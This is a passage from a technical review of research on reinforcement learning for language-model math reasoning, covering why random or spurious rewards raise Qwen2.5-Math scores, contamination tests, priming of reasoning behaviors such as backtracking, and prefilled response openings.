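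Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, ground-truth rewards added 15.3 points, and format, incorrect and random rewards each added about 10. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than all the models, the rewards other than ground truth changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each AIME has only 30 questions, and the team warns that differences below about 2 points may be noise. They suspect the 2025 questions are further from what Qwen saw in pretraining, so training had less existing knowledge to bring out.

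The starting score of 49.4% is also low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu included this study among the RL papers whose starting scores they compared with official or standardized results. In the study's own tests, the untrained model scored 63.2% with the prompt from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and 68.8% with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text before the question. The second score is only 2 points below the score after 300 steps of random rewards, so changing the prompt produced much of the same gain without training.

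### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues read the model's responses to find out what RL had changed. Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 contained Python code, which the model had no way to run. The researchers call this "code reasoning." For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, wrote 10.816653826391969 as if the program had printed it, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. The digits are correct, but the model predicted them the same way it predicts any other text.

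Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code. With most rewards, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but reached 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards, however, code use rose at first and then fell to 47% at step 150, while the model got better at solving problems in words.

The higher accuracy with code doesn't prove that code helps, since the model may use code on easier or more familiar questions. Its use of code depended on the wording of the question. It wrote a program when asked for 999 in base six, and did the same when the team changed the number, but it worked in words when they asked the same question as a story about 999 objects and the digits 0 to 5. The team concludes that Qwen2.5-Math probably saw many solutions with code during pretraining. Interconnects mentions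 signs that Alibaba trained it on synthetic solutions made with the help of tools, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without the training data.

Shao and colleagues then changed the amount of code directly, first by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The last column of the table gives the effect on MATH-500.

| Model | Responses with code before RL | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to start with Python |
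|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

This prompt test is inconclusive for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the placeholder text raised its accuracy even more. The team's second test used RL, with a reward of 1 for any response that contained the word "python", whether or not its answer was correct. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code, and its accuracy rose at least as much as with the prompt. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math line improved little.

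In a third test, the team withheld the reward from any response that contained code. The format reward then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that the gain from that reward had depended on code. The incorrect-label reward helped as much as before on MATH-500 but less on harder tests, and the ground-truth reward still helped too. Code reasoning can therefore explain only part of the gains. The team found that repetition was another factor. Rewarding responses that didn't repeat any string more than ten times improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, which tend to repeat themselves, but did little or nothing for the others.

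Qwen2.5-7B improved by making the opposite change, from code to words. It wrote code in nearly all its responses but was more accurate without it, and 94% of its gain came from questions on which it switched. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, also wrote code despite being more accurate without it. It got worse with the format and incorrect-label rewards alone, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when the team also stopped rewarding code. A weak reward can thus help or harm a model depending on the habits it starts with.

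### Methods tested only on Qwen

Many researchers had tested new RL methods mainly on Qwen models, so Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on ten models. Test-time RL trains on the test questions without their answers and uses the current model's majority vote as the label. One-example RL trains on a single question with its correct answer. Both worked well on Qwen models, and one-example RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points. They mostly gave no gain on Llama and OLMo models.

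Part of that failure may come from the setup. The team did not tune test-time RL for each new model. For one-example RL, they used the same question for every model, although the method's inventors say different models may need different questions. They also left out a term the inventors had used to keep the model's responses varied. Even on Qwen2.5-7B, the team's version reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the inventors' released model scored 71.2%.

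Shao and colleagues warn that researchers should test reward methods on several model families before claiming that the methods work in general. In the version of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they add that researchers should run spurious rewards as a control, as they did. A new method that gains 20 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B has done no better than rewards assigned at random.

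Later work suggests that a model's tolerance for wrong labels depends on the subject as well as the model family. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a growing share of correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. But Qwen also did worse at that level on graph problems.

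Random rewards can also help models from another family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took an OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from early in mid-training and trained it on its own stored answers with random rewards. Its accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, with the best run ending at 57.0%. Because results vary so much between runs, a single run without improvement on an OLMo or Llama model is weak evidence that the model can't gain from random rewards.

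## Competing explanations of gains from random rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. These rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must have another source. Researchers have looked for it in GRPO, the pretraining data, the measurement of the starting score, and the state of the model when RL begins.

### Clipping bias

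Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping in GRPO, which they think amplifies behaviors that were already highly likely. The clip limits how much a token's probability can rise in one round to a fixed fraction of its old value, usually 0.2. A token at 0.60 can therefore rise by 0.12, while a token at 0.02 can rise by only 0.004. Interconnects traces the argument to *DAPO*.

Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so a net push appears only when clipping removes one of the two directions. Once a token is more than 20% above its old probability, clipping cancels further upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, so on average the token moves back down. A token that has fallen by more than 20% moves back up in the same way. But a token that started above 0.83 can't rise by 20%, because a probability can't exceed 1. For these tokens, clipping can only produce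 a net push upward, so the model's most confident choices should become more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, those choices include writing code.

In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also argue that the gains are artifacts of the training algorithm and not evidence of better reasoning. If all answers earn the same reward on average, the true gradient of expected reward is zero, so accuracy should stay flat. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with four algorithms. With RLOO and REBEL, which are designed to follow the true gradient, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under correct ones. With PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, random rewards changed accuracy considerably.

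They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two actions with equal expected reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not. This supports the idea that GRPO is biased toward likely choices. However, GRPO raised Qwen's accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another, which looks more like noise than a steady push toward better answers.

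### Gains without clipping

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping gives too weak a signal for the model to learn from. They split GRPO's objective into an unclipped part and the correction that clipping makes. For settings like those of Shao and colleagues, with clipping active on 0.1% of tokens, they calculate that the unclipped part is at least 17 times as large as the correction. In their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

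This calculation doesn't settle the question because it compares only sizes. Under random rewards, the larger part points in a different direction at each update and mostly cancels out, while a bias accumulates. After n updates, random pushes add up to only about √n times a single push. A steady push of the largest size the bound allows would therefore catch up after about 290 updates, and Shao and colleagues' run made 2,400.

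The training runs are better evidence on whether the gains require clipping. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with random rewards, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Mao and colleagues found gains in a set of 55 OLMo-2 runs in which no token ever left the clipping range. They also point out that Shao and colleagues' own appendix contains occasional high-scoring runs without clipping. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it may affect how often one occurs.

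These results are hard to reconcile with the flat curves for RLOO. When rewards are assigned by coin toss, GRPO without clipping also has an expected gradient of zero, so its curves should stay flat on average too. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell's team used different training questions, a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Any of these differences, or the number of runs, could have contributed to the different results.

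Clipping affects entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. In Chen and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in either case. In another run, on harder questions, the model became more confident without becoming more accurate. This counts against the proposal that random rewards help just by making the model more confident.

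### Test questions in the pretraining data

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination. If Qwen saw the test questions during pretraining, RL could raise its score by making it recall the answers. The researchers showed each model the first 60% of a question and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
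|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one example, the team gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed the same opening as a different question.

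Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the rates were 2.0% and 1.0%. This pattern fits the gains from random rewards, which were much larger on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 AIME. But the test mainly shows that the questions were in Qwen's training data, because Qwen may reconstruct a question and then work out the answer rather than recall it.

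The team then built a benchmark that no model could have seen. RandomCalculation generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, such as

$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such problems with correct rewards, accuracy rose steadily and passed their estimate of the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which go only to wrong answers, quickly damaged the model's ability.

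The team concludes that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But RandomCalculation tests exact calculation, while the competition problems in MATH-500 also test choosing a method. A habit that helps on MATH-500 might therefore not help on RandomCalculation, even if the model had memorized nothing.

Chen and colleagues add that the contamination probably doesn't extend to the training questions. These came from DeepScaleR, which draws on sources that Alibaba doesn't list for Qwen2.5-Math. Alibaba acknowledges that the close similarity between MATH's training and test questions may have caused contamination.

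### A starting score that was too low

Part of the 21.4 points may only reflect RL undoing the damage from a mismatched template. Liu and colleagues showed that this can happen, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found the same with Qwen's official chat template. During RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly returned to the score it had reached before RL when tested with no template and greedy decoding. The instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained on the template, gained little.

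Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples, since adding them requires no training. In the LessWrong discussion of their post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a reader objected that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score. If so, the higher baseline alone would not show how much the model gained from training. Someone agreed in a reply that, ideally, researchers would re-evaluate all the models with the same setup.

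A missing format instruction doesn't explain every gain. Chen and colleagues' prompt told the model to put its answer in a box, unlike Shao and colleagues' prompt, and accuracy still rose in some runs.

### Looking for memorized answers inside the model

Contamination alone doesn't explain why Qwen didn't give the memorized answers before RL. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose.

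To locate the change, Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model at different layers and measured how much of the accuracy came back. In Qwen, recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, it stayed very low throughout. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 retrieve a stored answer and that the later layers adapt to it. Scaling particular neurons in this circuit also raised or lowered the model's score on the tests they considered contaminated.

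The team used LiveMathBench as a clean control. The score on it rose only slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. The team tentatively attributes this small gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. When given partial questions, the newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the problem isn't limited to one generation.

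The main weakness is how they chose the questions to study. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterward, which would include questions the model learned to answer in another way, such as by writing code. They also treated MinervaMath as a contaminated test because scores on it changed a lot, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each. The activation experiments show where the trained model's new answers come from, but don't prove that those answers were memorized.

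### Strong models and misplaced rewards

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already do well on the training questions. Their argument, which they call reward misalignment, concerns the signal that right answers lose when a coin toss, rather than correctness, determines the reward.

They measure this signal by taking each right answer's reward, subtracting the group mean, and adding up the results. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right. With correct rewards, the mean is 0.75, each right answer is 0.25 above it, and the sum is 3. With coin tosses, the sum averages zero, so the average loss is 3. In general,

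$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

where Δ is the loss, n_c the number of right answers and G the group size. The average loss is 4 with 8 right answers and 1.75 with 14. A model that is usually right therefore has less to lose, and its losses vary less. This fits the team's observation that accuracy fluctuates less during training in models that start near 70% than in models that start near 50%.

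They tested the idea on models of different strength:

- **R1-Distill-Llama-8B**, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping. Training then collapsed at around step 150. With clipping, the model also improved.
- **QwQ-32B**, a reasoning model from Alibaba, improved when it trained on past AIME questions.
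- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** made little progress on the same AIME questions in 20 passes through the data.
- **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B**, which is weaker but may also be contaminated, gained less than the 7B model on the easier training questions.

Random rewards can therefore work outside the Qwen family, but these results provide little evidence about base models because R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B had both already gone through reasoning training. Chen and colleagues also say that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. They limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain may come from finishing more responses within the limit, as it did in Yang's tests.

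The formula also does not explain the gain. The average loss always equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided, whether the model is strong or weak. A smaller loss can explain why a strong model stays stable, but not why it improves. The formula is symmetric, so a model with 2 right answers out of 16 loses as much on average as one with 14.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) makes the related proposal that pass@k on the target task before RL is what separates models with surprising RL results from those without.

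### The same answers and rewards, different checkpoints

Mao and colleagues tested whether the answers and rewards alone determine the gain. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to arithmetic word problems. The team then trained each checkpoint separately on each set for 500 updates, with identical coin-toss rewards. They used LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices, and gave these matrices the same starting values in both checkpoints. They repeated each combination 16 times.

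| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set of answers, both checkpoints were trained on the same rewarded wrong answers. Reward misalignment therefore can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other. It may still explain why both checkpoints gained more from the mid-training checkpoint's answers.

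The two comparisons aren't equally strong. The mean gain of 4.5 points comes almost entirely from one run, which gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 averaged about 0.4. The difference between 13.7 and 2.9 points doesn't depend on a single run in this way.

In a second experiment, the team took a checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training and trained it on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction contained no problem or answer, so it must have helped by bringing out behavior the model already had.

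### Reachability and three stages of response

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far a model can improve from its current state under given training conditions. They define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, B the training budget, 𝔄 the set of allowed training procedures, U the randomness in a run and J the score afterward. The supremum (sup) is the best average score any allowed procedure can achieve. If 𝔄 excludes procedures that use feedback about correctness, it still includes RL with random rewards, so the average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on what the model could gain without such feedback.

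Reachability can differ between models that score the same. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. To see how this develops, the team trained 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 with correct and with random rewards, using newly generated arithmetic problems. They describe three stages:

- **Dormant:** After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. The mean gain was 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
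- **Receptive:** At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%. Random rewards added only 4.3 points.
- **Autodidactic (self-taught):** After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a start of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of this gain and ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

The mean gain from random rewards varied widely across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three. The name therefore describes what some runs can reach from some checkpoints, not an ability the model keeps once mid-training begins.

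The timing also depends on the task and model. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on looking up invented facts, but to only 8.5% on arithmetic. OLMo-3 7B showed large gains from random rewards later in mid-training than OLMo-2 did. SmolLM2 1.7B did not get past the receptive stage at any checkpoint tested.

The gains on new problems show that improvement doesn't require leaked test questions, though it may require practice on similar problems. OLMo-2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training questions and other material in the same style, and the learning rate schedule changed at the same time. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

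Their mathematics suggests how random rewards can change a model even without clipping. The average gradient is zero, but individual gradients are not, so training becomes a random walk. The typical size of the gradients in each direction depends on the model and the prompt, so the walk changes different models in different ways. Average accuracy can rise or fall because equal steps in opposite directions can change behavior by different amounts. The optimizer also rescales each gradient using earlier ones, which can make the average step nonzero, but neither effect implies that accuracy will rise.

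### Which explanations are compatible

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in RL rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) list clipping, contamination and model strength as rival explanations and consider the question open. These explanations conflict only if one of them is taken to account for every gain. Gains in runs without clipping show that not every gain requires clipping, and gains on newly generated problems show that not every gain requires contamination. The shared-answer experiment makes it unlikely that the accuracy of the sampled answers alone determines the gains.

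Weaker forms of these explanations can all be true of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A poor template can lower its starting score, random updates can move it away from that template, and memorized answers or useful habits can then raise the score further. Clipping can make some of these changes more likely. Contamination is also compatible with reachability, since a model that has memorized answers may need only a small change to produce them. But researchers can measure reachability only by training the model, so it describes which models gain but doesn't explain why. A high pass@k before RL might explain the gains. The shared-answer experiment doesn't rule this out, because the two checkpoints may also have differed in pass@k.

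An experiment on an open model such as OLMo-2 could distinguish between the remaining possibilities. Researchers would mid-train two copies on the same data but add a set of test questions and answers to only one. They would then train both with random rewards, with and without clipping, and test them on the added questions and on new questions of the same kind. They would also repeat the shared-answer test with checkpoints matched for pass@k.

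| Explanation | Expected result if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Clipping bias | Both copies gain on average, but only with clipping |
| Contamination | Only the copy that saw the test questions gains, and mainly on those questions |
| Low starting score | The gain nearly disappears when the untrained model gets its best prompt and a tolerant answer extractor |
| Reward misalignment | Different checkpoints gain about equally from the same stored answers |
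| Learner state beyond pass@k | Checkpoints with equal pass@k gain different amounts from the same stored answers |

Each combination would need dozens of runs, since a single run out of 16 can produce almost the entire average gain.

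## Changing a base model's reasoning behaviors before RL

Comparisons between model families can't show which property of a base model lets RL succeed, so some researchers change one property and rerun the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues changed the model's reasoning behaviors, such as checking a result or abandoning a failing approach. They concluded that a model needs some of these behaviors before RL can teach it to use longer reasoning well.

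### Two models and one puzzle

The team used Countdown, a number puzzle from a television game show. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle takes a lot of trial and error but little mathematical knowledge, so how much mathematics each model has learned matters less.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical PPO runs of 250 steps. They sampled four responses per puzzle, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for the right format. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

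### Four behaviors and how to count them

To explain the difference, the team looked for four behaviors in the models' responses. In the puzzle with target 32, they might look like this:

- **Verification** is checking a result, as in "30 + 4 is 34, which is not 32."
- **Backtracking** is giving up on that attempt and trying another combination.
- **Subgoal setting** is choosing an intermediate step, such as making 8 first.
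- **Backward chaining** is reasoning from the target, as in "32 is 4 times 8, so I need 8 from the other three numbers."

Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the distinct occurrences of each behavior in each response, then averaged the counts over responses. Zeng and colleagues instead reported the share of responses with a behavior, and *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behavior at most once per response. A response that backtracks five times adds five to Gandhi's count but only one to the count in *Critique-GRPO*, so rates from different papers aren't comparable.

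The classifier also detects only behaviors that a model writes out. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until one worked. A count of such checks can miss this kind of search.

Before RL, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviors more often than both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size. The larger Llama model generally showed the behaviors more often than the smaller one, but it still rarely backtracked. During RL, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama-3.2-3B showed little of any behavior throughout.

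These behaviors can help because they let a model make several attempts in one response. Suppose each combination a model tries has a 10% chance of reaching the target. If the model can try ten independent combinations in a response, recognize a correct one and stop, it succeeds about 65% of the time, which gives RL many more successes to reinforce.

### Priming Llama

To test whether the behaviors caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues primed the models, which means briefly fine-tuning them before RL to teach chosen behaviors. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles in each of five styles. One style used backtracking alone, three combined it with one other behavior, and one used all four behaviors. They told Claude not to use any behavior outside the chosen style. They then fine-tuned the models with five passes over 1,000 of the resulting examples and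 ran the same RL as before.

The table also includes a later experiment with web pages, and it gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training before RL | Result after RL | Explanation the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | – |
| Claude's solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviors | Large gains, matching or exceeding unprimed Qwen | Llama can't learn the puzzle with this RL recipe |
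| Solutions with all four behaviors but wrong answers | Same as with correct solutions | Llama improved by copying correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning | 30–35% | Any short fine-tuning on the puzzle is enough |
| Filler tokens as long as the real reasoning | 30–35% | Longer responses are enough |
| Web mathematics rich in the behaviors | Comparable to Qwen | Llama needs examples from Countdown itself |
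| Web mathematics with few of the behaviors | Limited gain | Mathematical text in the same format is enough |

The run with wrong answers is the most informative because its examples showed Llama how to keep searching without showing it how to solve the puzzles. RL could then reward the searches that succeeded.

All five styles included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether another behavior would be enough without it. The empty and filler examples removed all reasoning, not only the four behaviors, so a closer comparison would use coherent solutions that go straight to the answer.

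*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) made that comparison with Qwen and Llama models. On Countdown, examples with one backtrack gave the best reward curve during RL for all three models tested. Examples with no backtracks or with many gave worse curves. This supports the claim that backtracking helps on this puzzle, though more isn't always better.

When Gandhi's team primed a model with all four behaviors, RL strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Those two survived when the priming examples paired them only with backtracking. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) also found that RL can change what a model has learned to imitate. Its Countdown model first learned from complete records of a systematic search. After GRPO, the model and the search made different numbers of mistakes on the same puzzles, which the paper attributes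 to new search strategies.

### Putting the behaviors into web mathematics

Priming with Countdown solutions could have just taught Llama to play Countdown, so the team tried to give it the same behaviors through more general text. They first sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there.

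Qwen2.5-32B was then used to select OpenWebMath pages with many of the reasoning behaviors and pages with very few, and to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. Llama was trained on one of the two sets and then with RL on Countdown. It improved about as much as Qwen when the first stage used the behavior-rich set, but only a little when it used the other.

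The rewriting weakens the comparison somewhat. The prompt for the behavior-rich set required Qwen2.5-32B to include the target behaviors in the thoughts, while the prompt for the control set did not. Some of the behaviors Llama learned may therefore have come from Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, and not from the web pages. The experiment still shows that a small amount of text can change how a model responds to RL, but it doesn't show that filtering existing pages would be enough.

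Mathematical text can also help when it isn't selected for these behaviors. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, further pretraining on ordinary mathematical web text roughly doubled Llama-3.2-3B's average score after RL. Their tests required more mathematical knowledge than Countdown does, so the text may have supplied that knowledge rather than search habits.

### Raising and lowering a starting probability

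Priming makes a behavior more common, but Gandhi's team didn't set its frequency to chosen levels. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied targets simple enough to measure exactly, starting with the movie line that compares life to a box of chocolates.

They made three versions of each model. They left the first unmodified. They fine-tuned the second on movie quotes, a fifth of which were the line, to make the line more likely. They trained the third against the line until it almost never appeared. They then ran RL, rewarding only responses that contained the exact line. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained it.

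| Model | Raised version before RL | After RL | Unmodified version before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

All the models with a lowered probability stayed at 0%. The version of Qwen2-7B with a raised probability improved right away, while the unmodified version made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then quickly approached 100%. The two ended almost equal, so the unmodified version's low starting probability delayed its learning but did not limit its final result.

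The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B may have been learning slowly, since its rate rose about twentyfold, although Clay and colleagues describe it as a complete failure. With eight rollouts per prompt, for example, about 25% of groups would contain the line at a starting rate of 3.52%, compared with 4% at 0.48%.

The team repeated the test with a 2025 AIME problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% and reached only 10.2% after RL, or 13 correct answers in 128 samples. When the team raised its starting rate to 26.6%, it reached 85.9% after RL. Qwen2-7B had started at nearly the same low rate on the movie line and learned it almost perfectly, so the same starting rate can lead to different results on different tasks.

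Results improved when responses could earn partial credit. On the AIME problem, the unmodified model reached 92.2% when a judge model rewarded five intermediate steps, such as finding the correct relation between x and y. For the movie line, the team rewarded responses based on how closely they resembled it, and Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%.

Clay and colleagues argue from this that all-or-nothing rewards cause the limits set by a model's starting probability. Their results support this for rare outputs, but not for outputs that never appear. Qwen3-8B stayed at 0% on the movie line even with partial credit. The model trained against the answer 117 relearned the intermediate steps but still never gave that answer.

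These experiments isolate starting probability well, but a memorized line and the answer to one problem are much narrower than a reasoning habit. The fine-tuning also gave the model the output that RL would later reward. Gandhi's examples with wrong answers are better evidence about general behaviors because they didn't give the model that output.

### Choosing the first words of a response

A behavior that rarely appears in a model's responses may still be easy to bring out. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the first two tokens of a response can determine whether a base model reasons at length. They used prefilling, which means supplying the opening and letting the unchanged model write the rest. The probability of a complete response splits into two parts:

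$$P(\text{response})=P(\text{opening})\times P(\text{continuation}\mid\text{opening})$$

All three probabilities depend on the prompt. The first factor is how likely the model is to choose the opening, and the second is how it continues from there. Prefilling fixes the opening but doesn't change the second factor.

The base model Olmo-3-7B had to find the number of students in a school where 834 students, two-thirds of the total, take music. When its response began with "Answer" on a new line, it immediately gave the wrong total, 1,002. When its response began with a blank line and "Okay", it reasoned for 335 tokens and reached the right total, 1,251.

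The researchers searched for good openings without an answer key. For each model, they took its 20 most likely openings and used each one to sample 16 responses to each of 30 problems. They then chose the opening whose responses agreed most often on the final answer. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500. The RL models started from the same base models and had no SFT.

| Base model | Chosen opening | No opening supplied | Opening supplied | RL model |
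|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | blank line, "Okay" | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Olmo-3-32B | blank line, "Okay" | 69.8 | 85.2 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | "To determine" | 54.9 | 71.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | "Alright," | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B-Base | blank line, "The" | 19.3 | 50.6 | 62.7 |

The openings recovered between 72% and all of RL's gain. Longer responses alone can't explain this, because some openings made Olmo-3-7B write about twice as much as "Okay" did but score lower than it did with no opening. Ten openings with random tokens gave only 27% to 47%. The model could already solve most of the problems without an opening, with a pass@16 of 94.0%. Supplying "Okay" raised pass@16 only to 95.4%, so it mainly made correct answers more frequent.

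RL made the same openings more likely. The probability of Olmo-3-7B starting with "Okay" after a blank line rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues also compared the base and RL models' next-token probabilities given the same preceding text. The difference was largest at the first two positions and small afterward.

They then had either the base or the RL version of Olmo-3-7B write the opening and the other version continue it. When the base model continued from the RL model's openings, it scored 77.7%, slightly above the RL model's 75.1%. When the RL model continued from the base model's openings, it scored 43.7%, close to the base model's 41.7%. In this case, nearly all of RL's gain came from better openings.

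The opening seems to matter less for some models. Zhang and colleagues recovered only 35% of RL's gain on AIME problems when they forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin with "Alright". Wang and colleagues recovered 81% with the same base model, but they used a different opening and RL run, and tested on MATH-500. They exchanged openings only in Olmo-3-7B.

### Where the openings get their effect

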